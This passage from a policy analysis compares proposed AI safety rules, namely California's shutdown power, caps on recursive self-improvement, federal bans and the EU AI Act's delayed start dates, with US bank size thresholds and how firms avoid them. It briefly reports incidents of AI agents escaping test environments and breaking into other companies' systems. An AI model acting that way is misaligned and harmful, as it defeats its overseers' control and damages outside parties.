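Newsom revived the idea in September 2026 with an executive order telling state agencies to draft new safety rules, including parts of the bill he had rejected two years before (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with little or no human input) (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The state's Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

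The recommendations would also change who writes the ordinary safety rules. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework, but under the recommendations the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. If legislators take "all" literally, a start-up would have to comply even if it used fewer than 10^26 operations to train its model. SB 53 had been in force for less than eleven months. A firm that read the law in late 2025 would have known that the state would review the law's definitions every year, but not that the governor who signed it would soon want state standards and a shutdown power.

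Newsom's change of position may well have been reasonable, since the state pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. But an investor cannot predict which incidents will change a governor's mind, or what he will then propose. No statute yet specifies what would count as an emergency, what evidence the state would need or how quickly a developer could appeal. The answers may come soon, since Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

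### A limit that changes every quarter

On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest laboratories may use for recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The office would consider evidence including developers' monthly reports, verified by independent evaluators, on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to new capabilities.

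The newspaper's follow-up, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the office's powers as conditional. After a finding that AI was advancing at a pace that threatened security or developers' control of their systems, the office could restrict automated research, delay the internal use of new models or require developers to spend part of their computing power on reducing risks. The difference between the two accounts matters to an investor because a firm can plan for a standing cap from the start, whereas a conditional one depends on a judgement about the pace of progress across the industry.

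Quarterly cuts can also compound quickly. Suppose the cap starts at 20 percent and the law allows the office to cut it by at most a quarter of its current level at each review. After four maximum cuts, it would be 20 × 0.75^4, or about 6.3 percent. A single yearly review that could halve the cap would leave it at 10 percent. The quarterly schedule lets the office respond sooner to danger, but a firm planning a data centre with a five-year life would face twenty reviews.

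The damage to the investment depends on what else the chips can do. A firm that must cut back automated research can use many of the same chips to serve customers, so it loses the difference in value between the two uses, which may be much less than the cost of the data centre. A cap on the share of computing power used for such research also allows the total amount of research to grow. A laboratory that may use 10 percent of its computing power for self-improvement can double that amount by doubling its total computing power.

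The pending bill gives firms more reason to wait than an adopted cap would. In the earlier investment example, waiting for parliament to decide within the year was worth more than twice as much as investing at once. A firm considering a data centre mainly for automated research is in much the same position. Once a cap is law, each review settles only the next three months, so the firm learns little by waiting for one.

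Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. A firm's duties would then depend on its rivals' progress, much as they do under the European definition of high-impact capabilities. The sixth-fastest laboratory could use self-improvement freely until it overtook the fifth, and it might have no warning before that happened. A law could reduce this problem by naming the five companies a year ahead, though a new competitor might become dangerous in the meantime.

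In December 2025 no firm could have predicted these limits from SB 53. The danger was already publicly known, because in October 2024 Anthropic had added to its own policy a threshold for models that speed up AI research. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, its ban on "new substantive obligations" would probably block the bill's cap.

### When assistance becomes self-improvement

A cap on recursive self-improvement works only if officials can distinguish recursive self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI in research. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has begun a series on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to separate it from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be a programming assistant in one laboratory and run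 the research in another.

In one hypothetical laboratory, engineers use a model to write training code and check every change themselves. In a second, the model designs and runs experiments, and people choose which results to use. In a third, the model designs its successor and starts the training run on its own. The California governor's office describes self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input", which clearly covers only the third. That laboratory might escape the definition by having an employee approve each run after a few seconds' thought. A law that covers any substantial use of AI to build better AI may include all three.

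Even a cap measured in computing power depends on what the law counts as self-improvement. Suppose a laboratory spends 50 percent of its computing power on customers, 30 percent on training its next model, 15 percent on experiments and 5 percent on running the AI agents that help with research. The agents designed experiments that used 10 of the 15 percentage points. Self-improvement takes 5 percent if only the agents count, 15 percent if their experiments count too, and 45 percent if the resulting training run also counts. With a 20 percent cap, the laboratory complies under the first two definitions and breaks the law under the third. If the law excludes customer service from the total, all three shares double and the laboratory complies only under the first definition.

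One of Anthropic's thresholds avoids such accounting by measuring how much AI progress speeds up. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without the automation. Measuring use gives firms more certainty, provided the statute defines which computing jobs count. Otherwise the office could tighten the cap by changing how it counts, as the European Commission could with training compute.

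### Bans and the conditions for lifting them

California State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary halt to AI self-improvement and, in a separate bill, continuous oversight by outside evaluators. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the December package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

Democratic congressman Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The agency would also license model training and deployment, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Khanna said he based the bill on talks with safety organisations rather than requests from AI executives.

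Here the trigger lifts a restriction instead of imposing one. An investor would know from the start that self-improvement was illegal, but not when the government would finish writing the safeguards or whether the agency would then approve. A firm could do little to speed up either step. Delays by officials would hurt the firm, whereas delays in using an emergency power leave the public exposed.

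Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, by contrast, would permanently ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. If its definition is clear, a permanent ban is more predictable than any adjustable cap because it would stay in place even if researchers later found a safe method.

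### How much to leave to officials

The best reason to give officials discretion is that nobody can list every emergency in advance. In 2024, Karnofsky built his main example around weapons of mass destruction. The incidents that alarmed legislators in 2026 involved agents that escaped tests and broke into other companies' systems. Even then, in a post quoted by Semafor, Senator Ted Cruz described the bill he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as addressing "biological or nuclear threats". A power limited to those two threats would not have covered the hacking agents, though a power to act in an "emergency" could have.

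But officials may use a broad power too late. An official who halts a popular model causes visible losses, while the disaster that the halt prevents remains hypothetical. American bank law limits the temptation to delay by requiring regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. No similarly accepted measure exists for an AI emergency. The FRONTIER Act does require developers to report some warning signs. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve no harm, but objects that the government could still act only on large events. Commerce might therefore receive warnings for months before it had the power to suspend anything.

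Officials may also use the power for political ends. The June halt made some in the technology industry fear losing access to models at the whim of officials. California's proposals come from politicians with their own disputes. Newsom presented his recommendations as an answer to President Trump's inaction, and Bonta was suing OpenAI over escaped models when he sponsored the cap. Neither fact shows bad faith, and the lawsuit may have taught Bonta's office a great deal about the danger. But a firm has more reason to trust an order if someone outside politics must review it.

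Requiring a judge's prior approval, as Anthropic's draft does, protects firms best against political misuse but delays action when speed matters most. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order is a better compromise, because the government can act at once but must justify the order within weeks. An investor can also estimate the loss from 45 days without revenue. The final orders are harder to insure against, since three renewals of a 90-day order would keep a model offline for almost a year.

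## Duties that start when firms are able to comply

The emergency powers proposed in 2026 depend on how dangerous a model is. A legislature can also make a duty start only once firms have the standards, guidance or software they need to comply. The European Commission proposed such a trigger in November 2025, and the other EU institutions removed it within months.

### Why the standards were late

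Apart from its chapter on general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which it identifies by their use. Some are stand-alone systems used in areas such as hiring, education or border control. Others are safety components of products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Providers of both must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The Act originally applied these duties to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to products from 2 August 2027.

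The requirements are broad, and firms were supposed to find the details in harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the standards help firms translate the law into concrete processes. A system built to them is also legally presumed to comply. Without the standards, a firm must work out for itself what "robust" means, and may learn years later that the regulator disagrees.

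The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, a year before the legislators adopted the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. The drafters therefore began with a text that was still changing, and they missed the deadline. Member states were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would check products. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, a news digest citing Euractiv, reports that the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, the second deadline it had missed for that guidance.

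### The Commission's conditional start

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, would have replaced the start dates with a condition. The Commission would first adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and twelve months later for products. If no decision came in time, they would begin anyway on the backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

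The trigger was discretionary. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that publishing standards would not have started the countdown without the Commission's decision. The Commission also did not have to wait for every standard, since the supporting measures "may include" standards, common specifications and its own guidelines. It would therefore have judged whether its own guidance was good enough.

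The backstop limited the effect of this discretion. If the proposal had become law in late July 2026 and the Commission had decided at once, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun in late January 2027, about ten months before the backstop. Firms would have known the start date by 2 June 2027, because a later decision could no longer bring it forward. Every firm would have had at least six months' notice, but a firm that needed nine months to prepare might have had to begin before it knew the date.

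### Parliament and Council choose dates

Parliament and the Council both deleted the condition and made the backstop dates the start dates. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also supported definite deadlines, but wanted the Commission's guidance at least six months before the duties began.

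On 18 March 2026, two parliamentary committees voted 101 to 9 for fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty" (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament then backed them by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the change to both institutions' concern that firms would not know when the rules took effect. After the final vote, Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the law through Parliament, said it "was about establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines" (European Parliament, *AI Act*).

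| | Stand-alone systems | Systems in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | 6 months after its decision; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 12 months after its decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law since July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Industry was less united. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, asked for the fixed dates that the legislators later adopted. SMEunited, an association of smaller businesses, wanted the start tied to the availability of standards and official guidance. The telecommunications groups Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were in place.

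A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to design its own way of complying, so its main worry is probably when the duties start. A small firm that depends on published standards has more to fear from duties that start before those standards are published. A fixed date removes the uncertainty about timing but doesn't ensure that the small firm will know how to comply.

The support for fixed dates is also weaker evidence of what firms prefer than it first appears. Under the Commission's plan, the duties could have begun before the backstop dates but not after them. By fixing the latest possible dates, the legislators gave firms both certainty and the longest delay on offer. A choice between the condition and a fixed date in the middle of the range, such as 1 July 2027, would have been a fairer test. The result is better evidence about the legislators, who, to settle the date, accepted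 up to ten more months without the stand-alone rules, although some of them may have welcomed the delay.

Giving firms this certainty delayed protections for the public. Job applicants, for example, will wait sixteen months longer for the rules on hiring software than under the original Act. Niestadt reports that NGOs disputed the need for a new timetable and that the consumer group BEUC objected to the delay. The Commission estimated that the new timetable could save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

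### How fixed is a fixed date?

The original start dates were also fixed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin. During the negotiations, A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* advised businesses to keep planning for 2 August because the delay was not yet law. That was sound advice, but a firm that ignored it and bet on a delay could put off its compliance spending for more than a year.

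Firms may remember this if the standards are late again. The new regulation's preamble calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time" to avoid further delays, but gives it until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. That is only three months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin, half the notice Denmark wanted. If the other measures are also late, the legislators will face the same choice they faced in 2026, and a firm deciding when to hire compliance staff must guess what they will choose. With a written condition, the firm would at least know who decides and how much notice it will get.

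The exact date also determines which systems are exempt. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. (Providers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.) A firm planning to launch a hiring tool in October 2027 therefore knows the tool will qualify. Under the Commission's plan, an early decision could have removed that option with six months' notice. The exemption protects existing investments, but it also rewards firms for rushing a product to market and then not improving it.

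### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose an "automatability trigger", which measures firms' readiness by the cost of complying. A legislature could pass a rule now but let it take effect only when AI tools can largely automate compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI agents to take over much of this work, such as running safety tests, writing transparency reports and watching for incidents. They place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and they intend the trigger to appeal to both. The cautious side would get a law on the books, and the other side would get a limit on its cost.

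Their example is a law that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain models without authorization. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in compute to train and that made an untrained person 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost of engineering one, compared with using the internet alone. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which models it covered. The system could wrongly flag at most 1 percent of harmless models and miss at most 1 percent of dangerous ones. It would also have to be available to every regulated firm on fair terms, cost at most $10,000 per evaluation, and produce a summary that a person could check. The figures are placeholders for legislators to change.

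O'Keefe and Frazier admit that measuring such things would be difficult. To be 95 percent confident that a tool meets the limit of missing fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to see it correctly identify 299 of them without a miss, since 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. Testers would need to know independently that each one was dangerous, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial of a single company's models had ambiguous results. The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, since the sample wording allows "reasonable discretion", but firms would then have to predict an official's judgement again.

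Even a tool that met both limits could produce many false alarms. If it evaluated 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, it would on average correctly flag 9.9 dangerous models and wrongly flag 9.9 of the 990 harmless ones (1 percent). Half of the flagged models would be harmless, so the law would still need people to review the results.

### A ceiling on costs for small firms

Compute thresholds spare most small firms, but less reliably as computing becomes cheaper. Testing whether a model helps novices with biology still relies heavily on human experts, whom large laboratories can afford more easily than start-ups can. The automatability trigger would limit the price of each evaluation for every regulated firm. A $10,000 evaluation would equal 0.1 percent of the cost of a $10 million training run, though a firm that had to evaluate fifty versions would pay $500,000. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest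 that a subsidy could help smaller laboratories further.

They also suggest that a firm that properly uses an approved tool could receive a rebuttable presumption that it had complied, or face fewer inspections. It would lose this protection if it gave the tool misleading information. Regulators could approve only tools offered by several suppliers, to keep prices down.

The limit on what a duty can cost may matter more to an investor than when the duty starts. As with the American state laws, a duty that can never cost more than a small part of the investment gives the firm little reason to delay investing, even if nobody can predict when the duty will start.

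However, the ceiling covers only the tasks the tool performs. If the tool correctly flags a firm's model, the firm may still lose the income it expected from exporting the weights. If a law made developers wait six months before releasing a model, automation could not shorten the wait, and software agents cannot guard a data centre's doors. The law professor Paul Ohm argues that AI will bring the cost of compliance close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect a larger cost to remain. Automated work is not always cheap, as OpenAI found when it began monitoring its strongest models.

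### Late tools and early dangers

A trigger based on readiness gives firms a reason not to become ready. The companies best placed to build a tool for testing advanced models are often the ones the law would regulate, and they avoid the duty as long as no tool meets the trigger's conditions. A developer that could sell evaluations for $10,000 might charge $11,000 to stay above the trigger's price limit, or keep the tool for its own use.

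O'Keefe and Frazier expect the opposite effect, because anyone who built the tool could expect customers once the law took effect. That is plausible for independent suppliers, but they may need access to the strongest models, which the regulated companies control. O'Keefe and Frazier recommend giving such suppliers early access, along with subsidized computing power, shared data and advance purchase commitments. These measures would cost public or charitable money, and access would probably have to be compulsory where a developer had an interest in refusing it.

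Danger may also arrive before compliance becomes cheap, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. Progress in AI might speed up both, since a model good at finding software flaws may also be good at testing other models for that ability. In biology, the danger could come first, because a model might give useful advice long before anyone had enough laboratory evidence to validate an automated test. The duties would then not start because measuring the danger was expensive, even if a few large developers could easily afford it.

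The sample wording has no backstop date. With one, developers would have less to gain by withholding a tool, and investors would know the latest date the duty could begin. Legislators could also apply the duty early to the largest developers, who can afford human experts. But if the backstop date came before the tool was available, small firms would face the full cost of manual testing, and legislators would face the same pressure to postpone as those in Brussels did.

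## Bank rules that tighten as a bank grows

AI laws are too new to show what firms do as they approach a threshold, but American bank law has a much longer record. The National Banking Act of 1864 generally required a new national bank to have $100,000 of capital, or $200,000 in cities of more than 50,000 people. Most of today's thresholds are based on a bank's total assets, meaning the loans, securities and cash it owns. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a report for Congress, describes thresholds ranging from $48 million to $700 billion.

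### From 10 billion dollars to 700 billion

Congress set two of the most important thresholds in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets comes under a second supervisor, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and faces a cap on the fee it earns when a customer pays by debit card. The cap is 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, or 23 cents on a $40 purchase. That is about half the average fee before the cap, according to *Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), a study by two employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A bank that grows slightly past $10 billion therefore loses income on card business it already had.

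The second threshold, at $50 billion, was for banks whose failure might damage the whole financial system. For banks above it, the Federal Reserve had to set stricter rules on capital and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash quickly), run stress tests to see whether each bank would survive a severe recession, and require a plan for winding each bank down if it failed. The trigger was automatic, since no official had to find that a particular bank was dangerous.

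In 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion in assets and let the Federal Reserve decide which of the stricter rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used this discretion to publish four categories of banks, so banks could again look up most of their duties in advance.

| Category | Total assets | Federal Reserve stress test | Liquidity coverage ratio |
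|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50–100 billion | None | None |
| IV | $100–250 billion | Every two years | None, or a reduced version for banks with much short-term borrowing |
| III | $250–700 billion | Every year | Reduced, or full for banks with much short-term borrowing |
| II | Over $700 billion | Every year | Full |
| I | Set by a score of global importance | Every year | Full |

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover the net withdrawals it would expect over 30 days of stress. A bank's category can depend on its foreign business as well as its size. Northern Trust had only about $150 billion in assets when Labonte and Perkins wrote, but it was in Category II because it did more than $75 billion of business abroad.

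### Averages and transition periods

A bank's assets can jump for a few weeks when a large customer makes a deposit, so many rules compare the threshold with the bank's average assets over the last four quarters. The original stress-test rule for banks above $10 billion instead required four consecutive quarters above the threshold, which is easier to avoid. If a bank reports $10.5, $10.4, $9.9 and $10.6 billion, its average is $10.35 billion, so an averaging rule covers it. Under the stress-test rule, the $9.9 billion quarter restarts the count.

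Averaging also delays the rules for a fast-growing bank. If a bank triples in size over two years at a steady rate, it already has about $121 billion in assets when its four-quarter average reaches $100 billion. After another year at that rate, it has about $210 billion.

Transition periods add to the delay. A bank that crosses $100 billion by 30 September becomes subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests on 1 January of the second calendar year after that. Banks in Category IV take the test only in even-numbered years, so some wait another year.

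Regulators have also temporarily disregarded banks' growth. During the pandemic, government relief money flowed into bank accounts and increased banks' assets. In December 2020, regulators let banks with less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2019 use that year-end figure for many rules until January 2022. The exception was sensible because these banks had not chosen to grow, but it was not in the statute beforehand.

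### Thresholds that rise with prices or the economy

Most of the dollar thresholds stay fixed as prices rise and banks grow. *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation*, a critique by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, reports that the cap on debit-card fees now covers roughly 130 banks, up from about 80 when Congress passed it. A few small thresholds adjust every year, such as the $48 million threshold below which a bank need not report its mortgage applications.

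In 2026 the regulators moved to make such adjustments much more common. In June the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed raising the threshold for charging a bank as a large institution from $10 billion to $30 billion, and then adjusting it for inflation every four years. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that FDIC staff expected this to reclassify 76 banks.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested in January that thresholds should follow nominal GDP, the value of the country's output at current prices. That would raise the 2019 thresholds by 41.8 percent, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion threshold would rise to about $142 billion, and the $700 billion threshold to about $993 billion. In testimony on 1 December, she said the Federal Reserve was developing a proposal to index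 the thresholds in its own rules every five years (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026)).

The choice of index depends on what a threshold is for. The FDIC argued that a rule should not reach new banks "due solely to inflation", according to American Banker's *FDIC proposes indexing thresholds, rescinds Biden ILC rule*, and an inflation index prevents that. ABA Banking Journal reports that Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, prefers nominal GDP for rules about systemic risk because he thinks a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the economy. Legislators must still choose the starting threshold under either index. Tripling the FDIC's threshold is a decision to regulate fewer banks as large ones, and indexing only preserves that decision.

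Indexing makes a threshold easier to predict, but a long interval between adjustments gives banks a reason to wait. If nominal GDP grows 5 percent a year, a $100 billion threshold adjusted every five years rises to about $128 billion at the first adjustment. A bank with $98 billion in assets in the fourth year would benefit from postponing a takeover until then. If the threshold instead rose by about $5 billion every year, the bank would gain much less from waiting.

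Banks may already be behaving this way at the higher thresholds. Vivek Juneja, a J.P. Morgan analyst quoted in Banking Dive, believes US Bancorp has been selling assets to delay reaching $700 billion. That is an outsider's interpretation, but banks do have a reason to delay, because one that crosses just before the threshold rises would pay to prepare for duties that might soon no longer apply to it.

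### Staying just below, or jumping well past

An unusual concentration of firms just below a threshold, which economists call bunching, suggests that firms are avoiding the threshold. The New York study looked for bunching at $10 billion in assets by comparing roughly five years before the Dodd-Frank Act with five years after. Among quarterly observations of individual banks' assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, 48 percent were below $10 billion before the Act and 77 percent afterwards.

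In the study, banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets went on to spend the next four quarters above the threshold in 25 of 167 cases (15 percent) before the Act and 16 of 217 (7 percent) after it. Slower growth after the financial crisis could explain part of that fall. But it is a poor explanation for the bunching, because the distribution of banks did not shift in the same way between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

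Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks slightly below the Act's thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. In 2016 the New York study could find no systematic pattern at the $50 billion threshold, because only a handful of banks were close to it. Siedlarek and Wang, in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, later used data from 2016 to 2023 and found that bunching below $50 billion decreased after the 2019 rule replaced one large step with several smaller ones. This supports the view that the old threshold had discouraged banks from growing. It is weaker evidence that small steps cause less avoidance, because almost no requirements now begin at $50 billion.

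Labonte and Perkins counted 160 banks within 5 percent below one of the thresholds they studied at the end of 2020, and 128 within 5 percent above. They warn that regulation may not be the only reason for the difference. Small banks greatly outnumber large ones, so we would expect somewhat more banks below a given size than above it even without regulation.

A threshold meant to spare smaller banks can encourage them to merge, because a bank that decides to cross it has a reason to go well past it. If the new rules cost $20 million a year, that is about 0.20 percent of assets for a bank with $10.1 billion, but only 0.13 percent for one with $15 billion. Labonte and Perkins cite research suggesting that banks near a threshold prefer a merger to gradual growth for this reason. Banks approaching the $10 billion threshold slowed their growth, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, then grew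 faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

Avoidance can also hurt the people a law is supposed to help. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) studied a 1995 reform that introduced a two-tier system for evaluating how well banks serve their communities, with the dividing line at $250 million in assets. Banks near the threshold slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications in poorer areas, and other banks did not make up the difference.

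If size itself is the danger, a threshold that discourages banks from growing may be working as intended. Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax on size. The case for discouraging growth is stronger for banks with hundreds of billions in assets than for those near $10 billion, which are not generally considered a threat to the financial system.

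### Shrinking for the end of the year

Regulators score the world's largest banks on their global importance, using measures such as trading in derivatives and short-term lending against securities, and group the scores into "buckets" with different capital requirements. SUERF's *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* explains that moving up a bucket raises the requirement by 0.5 to 1 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to their riskiness). For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, half a percent is $5 billion of capital. Banks report the data used for the scores only as of the end of their business year.

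*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that these banks lowered their capital requirements by cutting back a range of activities at the end of the year. Banks with more to gain and banks that could adjust more easily made larger cuts, which a seasonal fall in business would not by itself explain. About half of the year-end contraction is due to such "window dressing", according to research by the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors, reported in FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Investment Executive reports that a few European banks appear to have avoided the list of globally important banks in some years.

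The scoring system spreads window dressing from bank to bank. SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important* points out that a bank's score measures its share of the total, so it rises when other banks shrink. A bank that leaves its business unchanged can therefore look more dangerous in December than it did in September.

Using averages over the year would make this more expensive, since a bank would have to give up business for months instead of days. The Basel Committee has proposed changing the framework.

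### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology and life-science companies and held their deposits. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when investors were putting large sums into start-ups, and had about $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. The bank had put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover fully, so customers had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

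Under the Dodd-Frank Act's original threshold, SVB Financial Group, the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, would have faced stricter rules once it had $50 billion in assets. Under the 2019 categories, it faced stricter rules only in June 2021, when its average assets passed $100 billion and it entered Category IV. The Federal Reserve compared the two sets of rules in its April 2023 review of the bank's failure.

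| | Without the changes of 2018 and 2019 | Under the rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2019 | April 2022 |
| First Federal Reserve stress test | 2020 | 2024 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full version, before the failure | Reduced version, from October 2023 |
| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale reduce capital | From 2021 | No |

Under the earlier rules, the requirements in the last two rows applied from $250 billion in total assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank passed the foreign threshold in 2020. According to the review, however, the bank might have kept its foreign business smaller to avoid these requirements if the earlier rules had stayed in force.

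Some Category IV rules did take effect in time to give a warning. In July 2022 the company had to start testing internally whether it could meet withdrawals, and it failed repeatedly. Its managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less cautious test assumptions, which hid part of the problem. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, and California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning.

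The review concluded that the changes of 2018 and 2019 had weakened the rules for firms like SVB, and that long transition periods had delayed even these weaker rules. regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's acknowledgement that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", although they would probably have made it more resilient.

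The review's figures support that caution. To meet the full liquidity ratio in February 2023, the bank would have needed about $14 billion more in easily sold assets, roughly a third of what customers withdrew on the first day of the run. Counting the unrealized losses would have reduced the company's main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the 7 percent it needed to avoid limits on dividends. The earlier rules might have helped more by forcing the bank to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter, since it would have had to explain a shortfall long before the run.

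Others give the 2018 law little or no blame. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, called the reform "essentially neutral" in the bank's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) took no side but gave reasons to doubt that the missing rules would have caught the problem. The severe scenario in the 2022 stress test assumed that interest rates would fall, but the bank lost money because they rose. The liquidity ratio also treats government bonds as highly liquid even when their market value has dropped.

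Bowman blames the supervisors' approach, which she says led examiners and the bank to "overlook or downplay" severe interest-rate and liquidity risks (quoted in Starling Insights). An independent review Bowman commissioned found that examiners were slow to act on risks they had identified, according to 杨's Chinese news report, *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*. This explanation suits Bowman, who wants to raise the thresholds. The 2023 review is also weakened by the fact that the Federal Reserve was judging itself.

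In July 2018, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer scrutiny of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Scheduled hours of supervision fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020 while the bank was growing rapidly, though the pandemic accounts for some of the drop. Supervisors were also reluctant to be seen applying large-bank standards early. The threshold was meant to set when extra duties began, but it also discouraged officials from using powers they already had.

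### What AI legislators can use

A transition period that suits a bank growing 5 percent a year can be too long for one that triples in size in two years. The delay matters even more for AI, because a laboratory could train several generations of models in the time Silicon Valley Bank had before its first stress test. The American state laws avoid this delay by giving a firm that becomes a large frontier developer no general grace period, though a small company then faces an abrupt change in its duties. A legislature could instead allow a transition but shorten it for firms that grow quickly, using a published formula so that investors could still work out when the rules would apply.

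Bank regulators also start with better measurements than AI regulators do. Banks report their assets every quarter under common accounting rules, and auditors check the accounts of all but the smallest. The European guidelines allow a developer's estimate of its training compute to be off by 30 percent, and capability tests are even less settled. Yet measuring assets well did not reveal the danger at Silicon Valley Bank. A standard indicator made its funding look stable because it did not show how much of the money was in large, uninsured accounts.

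Developers could evade California's proposed cap on self-improvement with something like banks' year-end window dressing. A developer can't temporarily undo a finished training run, but it could pause automated research while officials measure what share of its computing power that research uses, then resume. Averaging the share over all the computing used in a quarter would prevent this, but the average might hide a danger that lasted only a week.

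The state laws' $500 million revenue threshold could easily be indexed to inflation or GDP, because no AI laboratory controls either figure. Compute has no comparable index. Nominal GDP rose by about half in the seven years after 2018, while the compute used for notable AI models grew four- to fivefold in a single year. A few companies also decide how large the biggest training runs will be.

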